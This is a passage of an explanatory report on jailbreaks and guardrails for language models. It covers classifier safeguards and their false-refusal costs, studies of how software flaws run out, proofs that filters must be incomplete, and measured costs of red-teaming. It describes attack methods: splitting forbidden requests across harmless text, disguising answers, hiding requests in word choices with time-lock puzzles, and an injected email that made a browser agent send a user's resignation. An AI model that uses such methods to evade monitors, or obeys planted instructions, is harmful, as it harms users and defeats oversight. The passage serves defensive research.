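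Liang and colleagues found that the remaining faults often involved complicated reasoning or requests whose purpose was unclear. A question about how scammers gain people's trust, for example, could come from a fraudster or from somebody writing a leaflet to warn pensioners. Training the model to refuse all such questions would protect some victims, but it would also deny help to the leaflet writer. The researchers conclude that developers should remove the clear-cut faults and accept a balance between safety and usefulness, since removing the last few usually makes a model overcautious. They did not run another repair to measure this effect, but their experiment without the dangerous-sounding harmless requests gives some idea of it. Safety was two points higher in that experiment, and false refusals were nine points higher.

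### Attacks absent from training

Training a classifier on one cipher gives it some help with others, so to test whether it can handle a new kind of attack aimed at a known harm, researchers have to keep the whole technique out of its training. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers removed every example of one type of jailbreak, trained a classifier on the rest and tested it on the removed type, then repeated this for other types. Results varied by type, partly because some classifiers had less training material than others.

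Defenders can also try to make a safeguard depend less on the form of the attack. Latent adversarial training, proposed for language models in 2024, disturbs a model's internal signals during training and teaches it to behave well anyway, so trainers do not need an example of each attack. A related method, representation rerouting, tries to remove a model's ability to produce harmful answers by changing its internal processing. Peng and colleagues listed representation rerouting among the defences that people had publicly broken within hours of release.

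Anthropic's researchers concentrated on the content they wanted to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of written rules that allow, for instance, explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual refusals then wrote requests and answers in both the allowed and forbidden categories. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, wrapped some in known jailbreaks, and added automated attacks and plenty of harmless material. They used this data to train one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the answer as the model wrote it, so that the system could stop an answer partway through. The answer classifier might catch an unforeseen attack, as long as the forbidden content was still recognisable in the answer.

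In one test, 405 people were invited to attack a prototype protected by a classifier, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Each tried to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One submission appeared to do so, but only because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

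The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude website, too much for a commercial product. An improved version with the same subject rules cut this to about 1.74 per cent. It also did better against a sample of the red teamers' recorded requests, but the red teamers had written those requests to beat the prototype and never attacked the new version.

Sharma and colleagues tested unfamiliar attacks more directly on another version, whose rules covered only chemical weapons. They used 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques or alterations absent from the training data. Some were completely new, and some targeted systems guarded by classifiers. The guarded model stopped more than 95 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the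 computation needed by 23.7 per cent. In related experiments, larger classifiers were more robust, and larger versions of the classifier that read requests performed better on unfamiliar ones. Defenders can therefore also get some benefit from more capable models.

Of these results, this one best supports the claim that a safeguard can stop attacks it was not trained on. But the test included only attacks the researchers had thought of, many of which recombined published techniques, and attackers outside the laboratory have no reason to limit themselves to those.

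### The 2026 redesign

In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported that further testing had found two families of attack that beat the earlier design. In one, attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text for the model to put together. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer so that a classifier that saw only the answer could not recognise it. Both worked because each classifier read only one side of the exchange.

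The researchers switched to an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request, which makes it harder for attackers to find a disguise that works. They then reduced the computation needed by having a lighter classifier screen every exchange and send only suspicious ones to the stronger classifier. In the final version, the lighter classifier is a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal signals as it writes.

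Red teamers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. The table shows the number of high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The refusal rates are for ordinary traffic.

| Version | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
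| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust, but one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence for that. At the earlier design's rate, that many attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The three newer versions together provide stronger evidence of improvement, with eight jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, compared with nearly nineteen expected at the earlier rate. The comparison is still rough, because the classifiers guarded different models, the researchers changed the questions and payments between versions, and attempts by the same person are not independent.

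The later designs did seem to take more work to break. Red teamers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions on the earlier design, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. They found one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none on the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. However, Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the red teamers' failure to find one did not mean that more skilled attackers would also fail.

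Attackers who get past the safeguards may also get less accurate answers. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent and 49 per cent when the questions were put using two of the scattering-and-disguise methods. This offers some protection, since a would-be poisoner needs correct instructions. But the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

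The probe helps keep two safeguards from failing on the same attacks. Its scores correlated less with an ordinary classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and an ordinary classifier together blocked more attacks than either did alone. The researchers tested this on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data.

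### The price in false refusals

For ordinary users, the important change since the prototype is that the classifiers refuse far fewer requests. The prototype refused 44 per cent, or 440,000 in a million, and the 2026 redesign refuses 0.05 per cent, or 500 in a million. Most of that improvement came before the redesign. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, but their own rebuild of the earlier design refused only 0.073 per cent. The redesign did more to reduce computation, with the final version using about a fortieth of the computing power of the first exchange classifier.

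An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a high rate for a small group of users. Few people ask a chatbot about toxic chemicals, so a classifier could refuse many of the chemists who do and still have a tiny overall refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased false refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for general traffic.

Other classifiers handle this trade-off much less well. When Slater tested Meta's Llama Guard 4, it caught about 92 per cent of 520 attacks but flagged 224 of 520 harmless requests, or 43 per cent. His automatically written rules flagged an average of 1.54 per cent of harmless requests across three models, though the checking model was there to catch what the rules missed. A blocking rate is therefore of little use in judging a safeguard without the rate of false refusals, preferably measured on the same settings.

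### Whether patches are too narrow

These experiments are relevant to whether a patch stops one attack but leaves similar ones open, as Williams-King and colleagues argue. Their evidence is a comparison of nine attacks and four defences, which found the defences generally ineffective. They think defenders usually have to invest heavily in new techniques to catch up.

The strongest form of their claim is wrong for variants of a known attack. Peng and colleagues blocked most altered versions of a technique after seeing one example of it, and Piet and colleagues kept a detector effective for months without paying anyone to label new attacks. The claim is much more accurate for pattern rules, which gave weaker protection as soon as the technique changed. It also applies to a classifier that nobody updates.

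Finding a jailbreak can also take more work now. In 2024 a blogger could keep a list of working jailbreaks, whereas paid red teamers needed days to find a universal one against the better classifiers. Once somebody shares it, though, other attackers can use it within minutes, until the developer notices. Building the defence also took a lot of work. Anthropic's researchers needed thousands of hours of other people's attacks to find its weaknesses, which is close to the investment that Williams-King and colleagues said defenders would have to make.

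Their argument holds up better for new kinds of attack. The 2025 classifiers stopped most of the unfamiliar attacks in their own test, but red teamers later found two families of attack that exploited the classifiers' design. Cunningham and colleagues changed the design in response, and experts still got through a later version. None of this gives the guarantee that Williams-King and colleagues want for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, but the redesigned classifiers did block more attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests.

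The best results also come from a subject in which forbidden content is unusually easy to recognise. Instructions for purifying a nerve agent look dangerous whoever asks for them. A fraudulent letter telling a bank's customers to log in and confirm their details is harder to recognise, because its text may be identical to a routine letter from the bank.

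## Whether the faults ever run out

A developer who keeps fixing faults wants to know whether fewer are left each time. If a system starts with a few hundred faults, steady repair will eventually leave attackers little to find, but if the supply is practically endless, attackers will still find new ones after years of patching. Nobody has long enough records to answer this for AI systems, but researchers have tried to measure it in ordinary software since the early 2000s.

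### Counting flaws in ordinary software

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla looked for signs that people were using up the supply of vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. He studied 1,391 flaws in widely used programs, drawn from a public database run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He assumed that each flaw entered the code when the earliest affected version was released.

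He followed four products from their release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and RedHat Linux 7.0. If the supply of flaws was shrinking, people should have reported fewer each quarter as a product aged. He found no reliable decline in any of the four. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, the fitted curve implied that half the flaws are found in about 2.8 years. Discoveries of the most serious flaws declined slightly more slowly than discoveries of the rest.

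These results don't show that the supply of flaws is endless. FreeBSD 4.0 had only 39 known flaws, few enough for random variation to hide a real decline, and Rescorla claimed only that his data could not rule out a constant rate. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) took his analysis to mean that the supply seemed "practically inexhaustible". That fitted the blogger's rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of commercial code, which implies 10,000 such bugs in a product with 30 million lines.

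Ozment and Schechter reached a different result with better data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). Rescorla's database often left out older versions that contained the same flaw, so old flaws could look new. Ozment and Schechter instead went through the full history of the code of OpenBSD, a free operating system, to find when each flaw had entered it. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first. They reasoned that if even OpenBSD showed no improvement, less careful projects probably wouldn't either.

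Between May 1998 and November 2005, people reported 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, of which 87 had been there since the start. Reports of those original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. A reliability model that fitted the data suggested that people had found 67.6 per cent of the original flaws, which would leave about 40. By the same model, the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42.

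The supply of original flaws did shrink, but slowly. Half of those that people found took more than two and a half years to come to light. New and altered code brought in the other 53 flaws. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had suggested a faster decline in the original flaws, but it used less data. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. It found that both programs became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. Old code can improve through repair even if its programmers make as many mistakes as before. An AI developer that replaces its model every year leaves little time for such slow repair.

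A fall in reports can also mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that they could not measure how many people searched OpenBSD, for how long or with what skill. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined the Mozilla project and two Apache server programs and found no evidence that the rate of fixes was falling. In Mozilla and one of the Apache programs, the number of people fixing vulnerabilities rose and fell with the number of fixes.

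The clearest case is OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. In 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read the memory of web servers. The project then received far more attention, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). According to the same study, a short list of known vulnerabilities may only mean that a project puts little effort into finding them.

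### What AI found in old code

Many more searches for faults began in 2026, and many of the new searchers used AI. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November review that has not yet been peer-reviewed, compared the claims made for AI bug-finders with a decade of public records. The main public list gained 89,749 vulnerabilities between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where the age of the code was known, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in July to October 2026 as in 2025.

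Most of that increase came from the overall rise in reports. The share of old bugs among those that could be dated also rose, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The review could date most bugs in the Linux kernel but only 2 to 3 per cent of the others, so the figures describe a small part of all software. They also don't show how much of the rise was due to AI, because few records name the tool that found the bug. The number of records crediting an AI system rose from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, but this was still under 3 per cent of the total. The number of people and organisations credited with finding bugs also rose, from 3,987 to 10,326.

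More direct evidence shows that AI can find faults that earlier searchers missed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reported vulnerabilities in code that experts had examined for years and tested with fuzzers, programs that feed software random or altered input to make it fail. Independent firms checked 1,752 of the model's findings and confirmed 90.6 per cent.

A long period with few new bug reports was therefore weaker evidence of clean code than it had seemed. Reviewers had removed many of the bugs they could find, and the rest stayed hidden until someone used a different method. The N/(e × t) bound has the same weakness, since it assumes that each fault's chance of appearing in a test stays fixed. A better searcher raises that chance for faults that earlier tests almost never triggered. For the company with the chat assistant, a year in which human testers found no new jailbreaks would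 be weak evidence of what an attacker could find with next year's model.

Better searchers might eventually find all the faults, and some practitioners whom Lbath and colleagues cite expect the surge to end once AI has gone through existing code. Others, including Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, argue that fixing bugs one by one will never end. The records don't yet show which forecast is right. Reports were still rising in October 2026, and the review found "no sign of exhaustion so far" in the code it could date, but a surge that will end soon would look the same while it was still growing.

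### When fixing a flaw is worth it

Even if the supply is very large, fixing a flaw helps if attackers would otherwise have found that same flaw. Rescorla built a cost calculation around this. Suppose a friendly researcher finds a flaw, and r is the chance that an attacker will later find it independently. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and they can attack everyone who hasn't yet installed the fix, at a cost of C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the flaw. In that case the attacker first does damage in secret, costing C_priv, and the flaw then becomes public anyway. Publishing reduces the expected damage only if

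r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Publishing a flaw does more good than harm only if someone else is likely enough to find it too. If the flaw would do equal damage whether attackers exploited it in secret or after publication, that chance, r, has to be more than a half. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, two people would almost never find the same one, so r would be close to zero and publishing would do more harm than good. Rescorla suggested moving some of the effort from finding flaws to recovering from attacks.

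By his calculation, patching is easier to justify for a company that runs its own chatbot. The company can update its classifier for everyone at once without announcing what it fixed, so C_pub is small and even a small r justifies the patch. Rescorla noted that private fixes change the result, and that they are generally impossible for open-source software. They are equally impossible for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

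He also assumed that people find flaws in random order. Thor Lancelot Simon immediately objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, different people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question. Lbath and colleagues cite a later estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 per cent of privately held, unpatched vulnerabilities each year.

AI may be raising that figure. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. If attackers and defenders use similar models that find the same faults first, a defender who fixes those faults removes much of what attackers would have found. Patching would then help more than it would if both sides searched at random, even with many faults left.

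### A proof that guardrails are incomplete

Some researchers have tried to settle the question for AI mathematically. Vassilev (2025), a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

In his terms, a policy is an organisation's rules for which prompts (the messages users send) its system should block. Guardrails are the safeguards that enforce the policy. He represents them all as a checker, a program that receives a statement, such as "the policy forbids this prompt", and a proposed proof. It accepts them only if the statement is true and the proof is valid.

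Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent, fixed set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. A very short program can print the letter "a" a million times, but printing a million random letters usually takes a program about as long as the text. The argument has five steps:

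1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence and telling the model to ignore it.
2. Choose a number n. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts, it is true that every program that prints them is longer than n bits.
3. Write a search program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. It stops when the checker accepts a proof that some prompt needs a program longer than n bits, and then prints that prompt.
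4. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the search program has a fixed length. For a large enough n, the whole search program is therefore shorter than n bits.
5. If the search program ever stopped, it would print a prompt that supposedly needs a longer program. This is a contradiction, so it never stops. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of this kind, although by step 2 many of the statements are true.

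Vassilev concludes that some harmful prompts will get past any policy. In its June 2026 announcement, NIST reports him as saying that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

The five steps establish that some truths are unprovable, but Vassilev's conclusion about jailbreaks doesn't follow from them. The unprovable truths concern the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt. A filter has to decide whether the prompt is forbidden, and it can do so without any information about that program.

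A system that refuses every prompt shows the gap in the proof. Its policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so all five steps apply to it, but nobody can get a forbidden answer from it. Step 3 also requires a program that lists every forbidden prompt up to a given length. A company with that program could block exactly those prompts, so the proof's assumptions allow a perfect filter.

Real systems limit the length of prompts, so Vassilev gives a second version for a finite set of prompts. This version has a further problem in the case where short programs can print every forbidden prompt. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove the opposite as support for his theorem, but the opposite is false in that case, so a checker should fail to prove it. With finitely many prompts, a complete list of the forbidden ones also exists in principle.

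The practical obstacle, as Vassilev says, is the number of possible prompts. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of just 100 tokens, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

His informal argument from language is more convincing. A request to explain how people break the encryption banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. The words don't show which, so a filter that reads only the words has to refuse some honest people or help some thieves. This gives a good reason to expect a jailbreak wherever the same answer can serve both honest and criminal purposes, though it doesn't prove that every useful system has one.

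### Hiding a request from a filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a narrower result about filters. They consider a powerful, untrusted model and a separate filter that screens prompts before they reach it. While training the filter, its builders can try prompts on the model and see the answers, but the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. It must also let nearly all innocent prompts through, so it can't refuse everything.

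The main theorem depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to open. The maker multiplies two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes the product, N. To open the puzzle, a solver squares a given number, keeps the remainder after dividing by N, and repeats this with each new remainder until they have done t squarings. The final number is the key to a locked message. The maker can use the secret primes as a shortcut, but cryptographers believe that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

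An attacker can lock a harmful request in such a puzzle and hide it in ordinary text. A language model writes by choosing each next word at random from a set of likely ones. The attacker makes those choices using the bits of the locked message, which look random. The text might read like a request for help with a birthday party, with the message hidden in word choices such as "cake" over "balloons". A model built for the purpose can recover the bits from the wording, open the puzzle and carry out the request.

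If time-lock puzzles are as slow to open as cryptographers believe, no filter can tell these prompts from real party requests while running much faster than the model. The theorem does not rule out a filter that has as much time as the model, because that filter could open the puzzle.

Ball and colleagues also prove theorems about stronger filters, but these assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example because they share a secret key. Under standard assumptions about encryption, no filter fast enough to be practical could then recognise the hidden requests. Another theorem shows that, for a specially constructed model and standard of harm, no efficient filter that reads the model's answers can distinguish harmful ones from safe ones, even with more running time than the model.

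Each theorem shows that some model defeats the filters. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct behave in contrived ways, but argue that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked equally artificial. In 2016 someone took more than $60 million from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network through a flaw that programmers had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a reason for developers not to dismiss such results, but it doesn't show how often artificial weaknesses become real, because the ones that stay theoretical get little notice.

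Unlike these models, the invented company's assistant was not built to look for messages in users' choice of words, so the fraudster would have to explain his code in the prompt, where a filter could read the explanation. The assistant also has refusal training, so it might decode the request and refuse it. Even if it complied, a filter on its answers could stop the letter. Ball and colleagues say such filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, which is truer of chemical weapons than of phishing letters.

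The company could also afford a filter as strong as its model. Ball and colleagues object that the company might as well use such a filter in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. But a filter that only answers yes or no has a narrower job than the assistant, so it may be easier to test. The company could limit the cost by sending only suspicious prompts to the strong filter, as Anthropic does with its two-stage classifiers, though a perfectly hidden request would not look suspicious.

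The theorem about prompts also does not rule out a safeguard that monitors the model's internals, such as Anthropic's probe, which might detect a request after the model has decoded it. This fits the paper's conclusion that filters outside the model are not enough. Real services also have defences that neither Ball and colleagues nor Vassilev model in detail, such as banning an account after repeated suspicious requests.

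Both papers also draw broader conclusions that have less to do with patching. Vassilev argues that there are truths no AI will ever be able to prove, but he adds that humans have similar limits. Ball and colleagues argue against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to use AI systems without goals of their own as guards over more powerful ones. Their theorems rule out a guarantee that such a guard will catch everything, but don't show that it would miss much in practice. The paper also suggests that judging harm generally requires an AI that acts in the world, which the theorems don't show either.

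### Making attacks too expensive

Despite his result, Vassilev recommends continuous red teaming, continuous updates to the guardrails, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He argues that developers can still make jailbreaks very hard to find, because his proof gives attackers no method for finding them. According to NIST, the aim is for finding a new exploit to take more resources than attackers have.

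A useful system can be secure even though a correct guess would break it. Anyone who guesses a file's 128-bit encryption key can open the file, but an attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts through the best ciphers without finding a practical one. But attackers on language models keep finding shortcuts, and nobody can calculate the minimum effort needed to find the next jailbreak.

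Whether continuous patching can make jailbreaks too expensive for attackers has to be measured. Vassilev's proof can't settle it, because if the proof applies to a set of guardrails, it applies equally after every update. The company's goal is to make a jailbreak cost more than the attacker expects to gain from it. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a jailbreak costs c/p on average. At one cent per attempt and one success in 10,000, that is $100. A patch that makes success ten times rarer raises the cost to $1,000, which may be enough to stop a fraudster who expects to make $500.

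This plan works less well if attackers share what they find. If a jailbreak costs $1,000 to find and 1,000 fraudsters use it before the company blocks it, the cost is a dollar each. NIST quotes Vassilev as warning that when attackers find a weakness in one company's system, they soon try it on others that share it. A government or terrorist group may also have much more to spend than a fraudster, or may value one success so highly that no realistic price would deter it. The plan depends more on the measured cost of attacking current models, and on whether stronger models will lower that cost, than on whether an undiscovered jailbreak exists.

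Williams-King and colleagues, and Spelda and Stritecky, draw the opposite lesson from the same lack of an end point. They conclude that no number of patches can give the assurance that a dangerous system needs. The software studies partly support this: after seven and a half years of work by unusually careful developers, about a third of OpenBSD's original flaws probably remained. But those flaws were also becoming harder to find, which is what Vassilev wants. Making flaws harder to find may be enough against phishing, but not where one successful attack could kill thousands of people.

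Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by removing a whole class of faults. Of the responses that Lbath and colleagues graded, only memory-safe languages, which prevent most memory errors, had strong evidence behind them. In Google's Android, memory errors fell from 76 per cent of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. OpenBSD's developers also added protections that made the remaining flaws less damaging, which a count of flaws doesn't measure. A company can similarly reduce the damage from its assistant's faults by limiting the assistant's tools, but it doesn't yet have an equivalent of memory-safe languages that would make jailbreaks impossible.

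## Whether stronger models favour the attacker or the defender

Developers will find it easier to make jailbreaking take too much effort if stronger models resist attacks by themselves, and harder if attackers gain more from those models than developers do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures this effort by timing its own experts. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that they had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they tested.

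AISI compared how long experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for two leading models released six months apart. The jailbreak had to produce help with biological weapons. The older model took 10 minutes, because an attack that was already public worked on it. The newer one took more than 7 hours, and the experts had to invent an attack. If an expert's time costs $150 an hour, the cost of a jailbreak rose from $25 to over $1,000.

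Those figures come from one pair of models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. It is also hard to estimate from them how long a criminal would take. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts, who sometimes have help that no criminal gets. For one round of work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its defences, models with some guardrails removed, and access to its safety monitor's reasoning.

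Xander Davies, who works on these tests at AISI, gave more timings in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). Jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Times also varied between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours. Phishing letters belong with the 10-minute harms, so the 7-hour result is little reassurance for the invented company.

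### Smarter models are not much harder to break

AISI found that more capable models tended to be only slightly more robust to attacks. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. In a straight-line fit, GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). When Davies began this work, some people had expected the problem to shrink by itself, because a smarter model would understand what an attacker was doing and refuse.

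The comparison mixes models from companies that spend very different amounts on safeguards, which could hide a real effect of capability or create a false one. Comparing models from one developer would be more informative.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) allows a rough comparison between models of different capability, because GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI tested them on known prompt injections hidden in search results and in the output of other software. Sol resisted 91.0 per cent, fewer than Terra (94.6 per cent) but more than Luna (89.7 per cent). On jailbreaks in which the attacker adapts over a conversation, tested with the safeguards around the model switched off, Sol did about as well as its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.5.

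Robustness did improve a lot where OpenAI had worked on it. GPT-5.1 had resisted only 42.3 per cent of the same search and software injections. AISI likewise attributes the gains it has seen to money and effort, such as extra classifiers and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its defences stay the same, for instance because it understands a language or code that a weaker monitor cannot read.

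### The same attacks on four models

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, published a ranking of four leading models that it had attacked under identical conditions. Its researchers combined more than 60 published jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. They used the attacks to make forbidden requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the requests in one field.

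| Model | Jailbreaks from random attacks | Jailbreaks from expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Grok had 448 universal jailbreaks in all and Gemini had 249. Per attack, expert guidance produced jailbreaks at about 12 times the random rate on Grok and 26 times on Gemini.

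The zero results are harder to interpret. By the 3/n rule, 1,500 failures put the success rate of such attacks below 0.2 per cent, but the attempts combined the same 60 techniques, so they were far from independent. The cost estimate is loose for a similar reason. If the search spent $14,200 without finding a jailbreak, the average cost of finding one could be as low as $4,700, because a search with that budget would still have a one in twenty chance of finding none.

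A search limited to public techniques can show that a model is weak, since anyone could repeat the search, but it can't show that a model is strong. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard and left out more complex and expensive attacks, including those that adapt as they go. It also did not measure whether the answers would have helped a real attacker.

AISI's own work on GPT-5.6 suggests what such a test can miss. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours, even as OpenAI tried to block the ones it had reported. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them, apparently with no loss of skill. Unlike real attackers, AISI could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI had worked to block the reported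 jailbreaks by launch, so FAR.AI may have faced a better-defended system. AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The 7 hours from the earlier comparison and the "hours" from 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the subject and the testers' access were different. Still, AISI's experts have kept getting past the defences. Davies said that whenever defenders made progress, his team also developed more sophisticated attacks.

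Differences between companies' safeguards matter to attackers as much as the average strength does, because an attacker can take a refused request to another model. Improving Claude's safeguards doesn't make Grok any safer. But if the best-defended models are also the most capable, their safeguards can keep the newest abilities from attackers until less capable models catch up. AISI calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and thinks society could use it to prepare, though it expects each ability to become cheaper and harder to contain over time.

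### A model that attacks its successors

Human experts are scarce, so developers have begun to use AI to do the testing. OpenAI did this for Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. Anyone who can get the agent to read their text, for example by sending an email, can attempt a prompt injection.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to find prompt injections. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond, including reasoning that outsiders never see. It then revises the draft and tries again. Training rewards it for attacks that work. When the attacking model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI retrains the agent on the cases where the agent fails and looks for improvements to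 the monitoring and instructions around the agent.

In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The attacking model could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI retrained the agent and sent the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025. The post shows that the cycle can run this way, but it gives no success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much the update helped. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely to ever be fully "solved" and, like NIST, aims to make attacks more expensive.

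In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger effort, in which an attacking model and defending models train against each other. The attacker, GPT-Red, started as a copy of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then trained it with roughly as much computing power as it had used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to do more of whatever earns a reward.

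In a round of training, the defender might search a user's mail for an invoice while GPT-Red tries to make it leak a password. GPT-Red can rewrite only one email. It tests drafts on the defender, then submits a final version. Automatic checks reject the submission if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker could not reach. Otherwise, the defender reads the planted email. GPT-Red earns a reward if the password leaks, and the defender earns one if it ignores the planted text and finds the invoice. Training adjusts both models before the next round.

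*GPT-Red*, OpenAI's paper on the attacker of the same name, gives some evidence that training an attacker and a defender against each other produces more than one attack strategy. During a long run, GPT-Red's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Its attacks were crude at first and became more elaborate. Defenders that trained against an improving attacker ended up more robust than those that faced a fixed one.

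With only one defender to beat, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of strategies, so the researchers added many defenders with different weaknesses. In an experiment with nine defenders, attacks that beat one did not always beat the others. This is encouraging for the search for attacks, but it also suggests that fixing one model's weakness may do little for another model.

In Anderson's example, Brian and the attacker both looked for bugs at random. GPT-Red improves on Brian's search by learning where to look, and OpenAI can also give it access to reasoning that an outside attacker can't see.

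### What GPT-Red found and what it missed

These results are OpenAI's own, and no outsider has published an exact replication. The most striking one comes from a copy of a public competition in which people had tried to hijack AI agents. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red*, the attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers. The attacking model had not seen any of the scenarios in training.

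Part of that gap may come from the chance to test attacks before using them. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and much better when it could test its drafts on the target. GPT-Red had the same opportunity and used it more effectively. The researchers also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never find, which the competition didn't test because it set the scenarios in advance.

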